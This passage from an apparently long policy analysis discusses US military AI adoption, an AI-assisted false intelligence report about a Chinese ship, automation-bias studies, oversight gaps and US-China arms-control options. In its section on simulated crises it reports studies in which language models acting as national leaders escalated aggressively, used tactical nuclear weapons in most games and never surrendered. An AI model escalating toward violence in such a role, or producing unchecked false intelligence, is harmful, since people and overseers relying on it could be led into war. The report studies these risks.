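| Last look | Officials examined the intelligence behind the report, found the error and stopped the operation. | Yes |

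The analyst had the best chance to catch the mistake, by comparing the chatbot's conclusion with the intelligence on the manifest. Officials seem to have learned about the chatbot only when they looked into the report, so the report probably had no clear notice that AI had helped produce it. With such a notice, which takes seconds to add, every later reader would have known what to check.

The last check worked and nobody boarded the ship, as defenders of rapid adoption can fairly point out. But the check came very late, and no account suggests that it was a routine step that would catch the next error. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar mistakes had happened before and the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI errors when they choose targets.

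The whole account rests on unnamed sources. In the part of CNN's text reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four sources described the plan to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, two said that aircraft were in the air, and only one said that the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) notes that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

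The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions before publication. An official later told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning". Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) reports that the department also defended its "rigorous verification" of intelligence. If CNN's account is right, that verification began after the aircraft had taken off.

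### The office meant to organise the checks

The Pentagon adopted "Responsible AI", its approach to safe and trustworthy AI, partly to deploy AI faster. Like Steckler, it argues in its 2022 plan that troops adopt a system sooner if they trust it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the results in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon's AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete in April (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was reorganising (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026).

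The department reported 378 uses of AI in February. The armed services and agencies do most of the work of checking them, while the three people in the central office are supposed to give them guidance and help them learn from one another. Its main forum for this, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance for generative AI.

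The gap seems to have wasted time as well as weakened oversight. Air Force officials had trouble getting information about other services' practices while building their own oversight system, and Joint Staff officials struggled to coordinate their tasks under the 2022 plan. A shortage of central staff can slow adoption when each service has to develop its own checks.

GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI system each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had taken steps to do so. But four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten systems are too few to represent the whole department. The auditors also did not link the vacancies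 to any accident, so their findings can't explain the false report on the Chinese ship. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing needs and to give the council a charter.

The Pentagon also has trouble working out whom to train. In an earlier audit, GAO told it to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. The Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. In May, GAO still listed its workforce recommendations as open. Until the Pentagon identifies those jobs, it can't say what share of the people in them have had suitable training.

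Hegseth's cuts in May 2025 also reduced weapons-testing staff, leaving the operational testing office with 46 people. With fewer testers, the office may run fewer tests, but new systems may also wait longer to be tested.

### Why a human check can fail

Officials often answer worries about military AI by promising that a person will make the decision, but this helps only if that person can reject the machine's answer when it is wrong. Several experiments have measured automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer even when they have reason to doubt it.

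*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 people in all. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures of enemies and civilians, then had to recall which kind one of the pictures showed and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave random advice, and participants could change their decision. When the robot disagreed with them, they usually did. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

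A common remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook's participants did that and still deferred to the machine. But they were ordinary volunteers who had little time and had to rely on memory, whereas an intelligence analyst can go back to the evidence.

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

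In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to perform a military task, identifying aircraft. They gave some participants advice from a human analyst or an AI system and let participants change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make them more likely to accept wrong answers from AI.

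Time pressure probably makes this worse. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that one American targeting officer thought he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

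The deadly strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab has become the main example in this debate. The military had missed a note identifying the building as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This doesn't show that AI caused the strike, since a planner working from paper files could have missed the same note. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A shortage of these specialists gives a military more to gain from AI, but it also leaves fewer people who can notice the AI's mistakes.

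### Language models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied a more extreme case, in which the models make the decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted what its rival would do, sent a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

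At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in, even when it was losing, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a stated deadline approached. A military that uses AI to speed up its decisions may create similar time pressure.

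Payne's results fit the earlier studies that Fujimoto and Benz describe, in which other models also escalated. This makes it less likely that the escalation resulted from one badly designed game. But 21 games is a small sample, and newer models have replaced all three that Payne used.

The games also differ greatly from real command. A president has advisers, allies, uncertain intelligence and a family who could die in the war, while a model playing a fictional leader has only text and may act like a leader in a thriller. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

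*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how models and 214 national security experts responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on much of the general approach but often chose different actions. The models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on which model was used and how it was instructed. Models told to behave as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths acted much like the others, so models are poor substitutes for a varied group of people.

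Like the earlier studies, these experiments are mainly evidence against giving a model authority over force, which the Pentagon says it doesn't intend to do. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an Arms Control Association article, argues that AI can give leaders false confidence in what they know about a crisis. That may be the greater danger when a model only advises a commander. A person would still decide, as people did about the Chinese ship, but based on a mistake they could not see.

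### What speed gains and delay costs

Deploying AI quickly is easiest to justify for work that people can't do fast enough, such as the targeting that Maven reportedly sped up in exercises and in Iran. If a headquarters takes a day to locate a mobile missile launcher, the launcher will often have moved by then, making the answer wrong.

AI may also save a lot of time in office work, even with thorough checks. Emil Michael said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). His estimate may leave out the time needed to check the draft, but if someone spent 40 hours checking every fact, the office would still save 155 hours.

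There is less evidence that AI makes military decisions more accurate. Manson reported in 2024 that soldiers identified objects in images correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven's software about 60 percent. The software has presumably improved since then. Even at 60 percent, it could help decide which images a person should look at first, but not what to strike.

A fair test of AI has to compare its mistakes with the ones people make without it. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook American fighter jets over the Red Sea for incoming missiles. The ship fired at two of them within about a minute, hitting the first and narrowly missing the second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found the officer on watch gave no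 order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Software that instantly compared the radar contacts with the positions of friendly aircraft might have prevented the shooting, so delaying such a tool could lead to deaths.

American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1993, when the US government accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks. Inspectors then searched the cargo in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. The mistake damaged relations with Beijing, but the dispute moved slowly enough for the governments to arrange an inspection. In 2026, American aircraft were in the air before officials discovered where the claim about the cargo had come from.

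### Which checks are worth the time

Kane and Chaudhry usefully distinguish security accreditation from testing whether a system works, but either kind of check can be good or bad. A network review adds a great deal of safety if it finds a way for Chinese hackers to get in, but only adds time if it repeats another office's review of identical software or ends after the developer has replaced the model. A test of a targeting tool is nearly worthless if it uses clear pictures of parked tanks and the enemy hides its tanks under nets.

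Some useful checks take almost no time. An analyst can mark which parts of a report came from AI and attach the original intelligence. A headquarters can require a second person to read that intelligence before anyone sends armed forces, but not require this for routine summaries. Units can start using a low-risk tool while others monitor it for faults.

For checks that do cause delay, a simple rule compares the harm they prevent with the benefit they postpone. A check is worth its delay if

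*p* × *d* × *H* > *b* × *t*

where *p* is the probability that the system has a serious fault, *d* is the share of such faults that the check finds, *H* is the harm the fault would do in use, *b* is the benefit lost in each month of delay and *t* is the delay in months.

Suppose that a tool for identifying targets would prevent one casualty a month in wartime, but has a 20 percent chance of a fault that would cause 30 casualties before anyone noticed. A realistic test that finds 75 percent of such faults would prevent an expected 0.2 × 0.75 × 30 = 4.5 casualties, which justifies a delay of up to four and a half months. A paperwork review that finds 5 percent of them would prevent only 0.3, which justifies a delay of about nine days. These numbers are invented, but they show how a reformer could cut the review and keep the test.

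The rule also helps to judge Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks as if the country were at war. In peacetime the tool prevents few casualties, so *b* is smaller and less is lost by testing for longer. Using the wartime value of *b* in peacetime overstates that loss. Hegseth could reply that *b* should also include what units would learn by using the tool in peacetime. That is reasonable for an office assistant or a cheap drone, whose faults soon become obvious, but less convincing for a system that seems to work until a war, when its first serious mistake may be irreversible.

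Nobody outside the Pentagon can supply these numbers, and Hegseth's strategy doesn't require officials to collect most of them. For each check, officials would need to record how long it took, what serious faults it found and whether a later check would have found them anyway. They would also need to count errors and near misses after release, as the Senate's draft defence bill would require for autonomous weapons. Those counts would show how much harm accidents do, and the best choice in the earlier example of two rival states depends on that harm.

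Exercises could measure the value of a check more directly. Organisers could give two groups of analysts the same 200 AI-written reports, 20 of them false, and require only one group to compare each conclusion with the original intelligence. If each check took ten minutes, and the checking group caught 16 false reports while the other caught six, the checks would take about 33 hours in total, or a little over three hours for each additional false report caught. Commanders could compare that time with the cost of sending aircraft and a boarding team after the wrong ship. A third group working without AI would show how many mistakes people make on their own.

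## Can the two states agree on limits?

China and the United States have publicly agreed on one limit, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American official said their presidents agreed on a second limit, for major military actions, in November 2026, but neither government appears to have published a text. Outsiders can't check whether either country keeps such promises.

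Supporters of looser American rules expect China not to match American restraint. The diplomatic record supported that expectation fairly well in 2024, when the United States accepted international commitments that China declined. By 2026 the United States was also declining such commitments.

### What the presidents agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, where they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for prudence in developing military AI. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting, so there is little doubt that both accepted it.

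The Lima statement is narrow. It doesn't stop a president from ordering a nuclear strike because software mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles. It also doesn't cover conventional weapons, including those that could destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding in a CNBC interview. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

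A drone that finds and destroys a single truck without human approval would break the first promise but probably not the second.

The official Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents the idea as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the two men. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

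The two governments had been more careful in September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, when they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes their statements, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". They issued no matching statements after Shenzhen, which suggests that the presidents discussed military AI without agreeing on wording.

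Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out. Its meaning depends on a few undefined words:

| Undefined words | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Major" | The start of a war or a large campaign | Any attack that could kill people |
| "Involved" | A commander approves a plan, and machines then choose targets for days | A person checks every target |
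| "Military operation" | Attacks with weapons | Also cyberattacks and putting forces on alert |

Under the loose reading, neither military would have to change anything. The Pentagon's directive already requires human judgment over the use of force, and the PLA's newspaper already insists on human command. Under the strict reading, the United States would have to rewrite its directive, and both countries would have to abandon some of the drones they are testing. Neither country has announced such changes, so the loose reading is more likely.

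Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried, expects tariffs to be on the agenda and mentions no plan to put the understanding on military AI in writing. A joint text defining "major" and "involved" would be much better evidence of an agreement than a television interview with a treasury secretary, who has no military command.

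### Summits and votes

Since 2023, international summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, have produced statements that governments can endorse but that aren't legally binding. UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons aren't binding either, but a government's votes on them indicate its position.

| Date | Commitment or vote | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action at the first summit, in The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
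| December 2023 | General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | In favour |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action at the second summit, in Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Late 2025 | General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against |
| February 2026 | Declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The United States also launched its own political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023. More than 50 countries joined, but China did not. In 2024, an American official could fairly say that Washington was making promises Beijing would not make. That gap has since narrowed because the United States changed its position, while China's has stayed about the same.

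The international commitments a government signs are a weak guide to what its military does. The United States now votes against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons but has kept its own directive on them. The record shows that China is reluctant to make international commitments, but it can't establish whether Chinese officers use AI more recklessly than American officers do.

### The Geneva conference

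The most serious attempt at binding rules has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the treaty's November 2026 review conference in Geneva to open negotiations on autonomous weapons.

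The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured a binding agreement on autonomous weapons or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. After an all-night session, the conference agreed only that a group of experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide later whether it should be binding.

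Accounts differ on who was to blame for the failure of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing The Guardian, blames Russian objections. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) accused both Russia and the United States. Neither ABC News nor Jurist names China as an obstacle. Beijing may have been more flexible than Washington, or it may not have needed to object publicly because Russia was already doing so.

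### What China would ban

China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons since 2018, but it said then that it wanted to ban their use, not their development. It also defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable kind five features:

1. The weapon is powerful enough to kill.
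2. It acts without any human intervention or control during the whole of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
5. It learns by itself and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

Outside analysts usually take this to mean that a weapon must have all five features. Few if any militaries would want such a weapon, because they couldn't stop it and it would attack their own troops as readily as the enemy's. Humanitarian law also already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban that used this definition would require the PLA to give up almost nothing.

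Suppose the PLA sends a drone to search a stretch of sea for six hours and attack any ship it recognises as an American destroyer. The crew can call it back by radio, and its software doesn't change during the flight. Under the Pentagon's directive, this is an autonomous weapon that needs two senior reviews. Under the Chinese paper, it lacks at least three of the five features of an "unacceptable" weapon, because the crew can stop it, it attacks only certain ships and it doesn't learn. China could therefore ban "unacceptable" weapons and still field thousands of these drones.

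The Chinese paper is stricter about acceptable weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this would rule out a drone that keeps attacking after jamming cuts its radio link, because nobody could then suspend it. Yet the engineers behind one Chinese swarm claim that it can finish its mission without any signal. American diplomats could usefully ask whether China considers that swarm unacceptable or doesn't take "at any time" literally.

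The United States can't claim to be much stricter. Its directive allows a weapon to keep operating without contact as long as it stays within the time and area its commander intended. Washington also opposes any binding ban, broad or narrow.

### Why neither side can check

A single software setting may determine whether a drone needs human approval to attack. An inspector could observe that a drone requires approval, and its owners could remove that requirement the next day with a software update that doesn't change how the drone looks from outside.

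Cryptography can solve part of this problem. A program's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all its contents, changes if anyone alters even one line. Inspectors could record the fingerprint during a test and check it again months later. But armed forces update software constantly for innocent reasons, so a new fingerprint would prove little. Inspectors would also need to examine the weapon itself to confirm that it was running the program they had tested. Neither military is likely to let its main rival do that, because the inspectors could learn how to defeat the weapon.

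Even knowing exactly how the software works would not show whether a person is really in control. An officer with only seconds for each target may approve them all without reading the details, and the state could still truthfully say that a human approved every attack.

Records could reveal some of these empty approvals. If an officer approved 1,000 targets, typically spent four seconds on each, and never refused one, the approvals probably meant very little. Each military should keep such records for its own commanders, but it wouldn't show them to a rival because they would reveal its targets and methods. A rival would also suspect that they were forged.

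The same problems apply to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Neither country has inspected the other's launch system to see whether a person controls it. The statement is credible mainly because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. That reason is weaker for small attack drones, since a commander whose radio links are jammed may see an advantage in letting the drones act on their own.

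### What they could still do

Some measures need little trust or inspection because they concern behaviour each side can see. The most useful would govern uncrewed ships and aircraft that meet at sea.

During the Cold War, American and Soviet ships often manoeuvred dangerously close together. In 1972 the two governments agreed on rules against collisions and mock attacks, and their navies met every year to discuss violations. Neither side needed inspectors, because a captain could see whether the other ship was keeping its distance. China and the United States have similar but non-binding arrangements, including a code for unplanned encounters that Pacific navies adopted and a bilateral memorandum, both from 2014. But these rely on crews talking by radio, and an uncrewed boat may have nobody to answer.

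The two navies have already had a dispute over an uncrewed vehicle. In December 2016, Chinese sailors took an American underwater drone off the Philippines as its mother ship was about to recover it, and returned it five days later. A similar incident with an armed drone that defended itself could end much worse.

New rules could require an uncrewed vessel to identify itself as uncrewed, keep a minimum distance from crewed ships, respond to standard signals and avoid pointing weapons or targeting radar at them. Its owner could supply a radio frequency that a person would answer. If a Chinese drone boat repeatedly came within 200 metres of an American ship, the crew would have radar and video records of it. Washington could raise the violations without knowing anything about the boat's software.

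Advance notice of exercises would also help. If the PLA launched 500 drones near Taiwan without warning, American commanders would have to decide quickly whether an attack had begun. A message giving the dates, the area and the rough number of drones would make a mistake less likely without revealing how the drones work. A state could announce an exercise to disguise an attack, so commanders would still have to watch what the drones did.

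The two countries have made more progress on crisis communication, although most of it has not been put into practice. Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its AI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public statements did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether a military accident would count as an AI incident.

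A separate military agreement might deal with accidents of that kind. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In mid-November, the Russian magazine Profil relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the American administration were slowing the talks. The delay therefore can't be blamed on Chinese reluctance alone.

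A hotline also depends on someone answering it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. This is one reason to practise using a hotline before an emergency. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Monthly test calls between duty officers would be an inexpensive way to start.

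Shared testing standards are harder to arrange but could improve the weapons themselves. The two militaries could agree on what every test of an autonomous weapon should cover, such as lost radio links, false signals, and civilian ships that resemble warships. Each would run its own tests and keep the results private. Chinese specialists already complain that the PLA's testing is weak, so some officers might welcome shared standards. The Pentagon would have to judge whether the lower risk of accidents was worth making Chinese weapons more reliable.

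### Whether unverified pledges are worth having

Sceptics can say that a promise is easy to make and to break when its terms are undefined and nobody can check compliance. They can add that the Shenzhen understanding would bind the two countries unequally. If the Pentagon broke it, an official might leak the story and senators might hold hearings, but nobody in China could safely do the same. American officers might therefore obey a rule that Chinese officers ignored, which is the outcome Emil Michael wants to avoid when he refuses to put limits in writing.

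This objection is strong against a strict and unverifiable ban, such as a promise never to field drones that attack without approval. If China cheated, the United States might not find out until a war. It is much weaker against the understanding Bessent described. If "involved" is defined so loosely that neither military has to change anything, keeping the promise can't put the United States at a disadvantage.

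A vague promise may still do some good. An officer who is asked to automate a dangerous decision can cite the president's commitment as a reason to refuse, and diplomats can use it to start asking for definitions. The promise may also affect what each government expects of the other. In the earlier example of two rival states, when accidents take 4 points off a state's score, it should drop its safety checks only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. A pledge that lowered its estimate from 55 to 45 percent would therefore lead it to keep its checks. But if the pledge was false and the rival dropped its checks, the state would score −7 instead of the −6 it would have scored by dropping its own, so governments should not change their estimates because of a pledge alone.

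The case for hotlines and rules at sea is stronger, because they help even when neither side trusts the other. In the same example, each state's accidents take 2 points from its rival. If quick communication halved that damage, each state would be a point better off even after both had dropped their checks. The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 shows how such communication could matter. If American forces had boarded the ship, Washington would have needed a working channel to convince Beijing within hours that it had made a mistake and was not starting a blockade. Even with a channel, American officials might have been too embarrassed to blame a chatbot, and Beijing might not have believed them.
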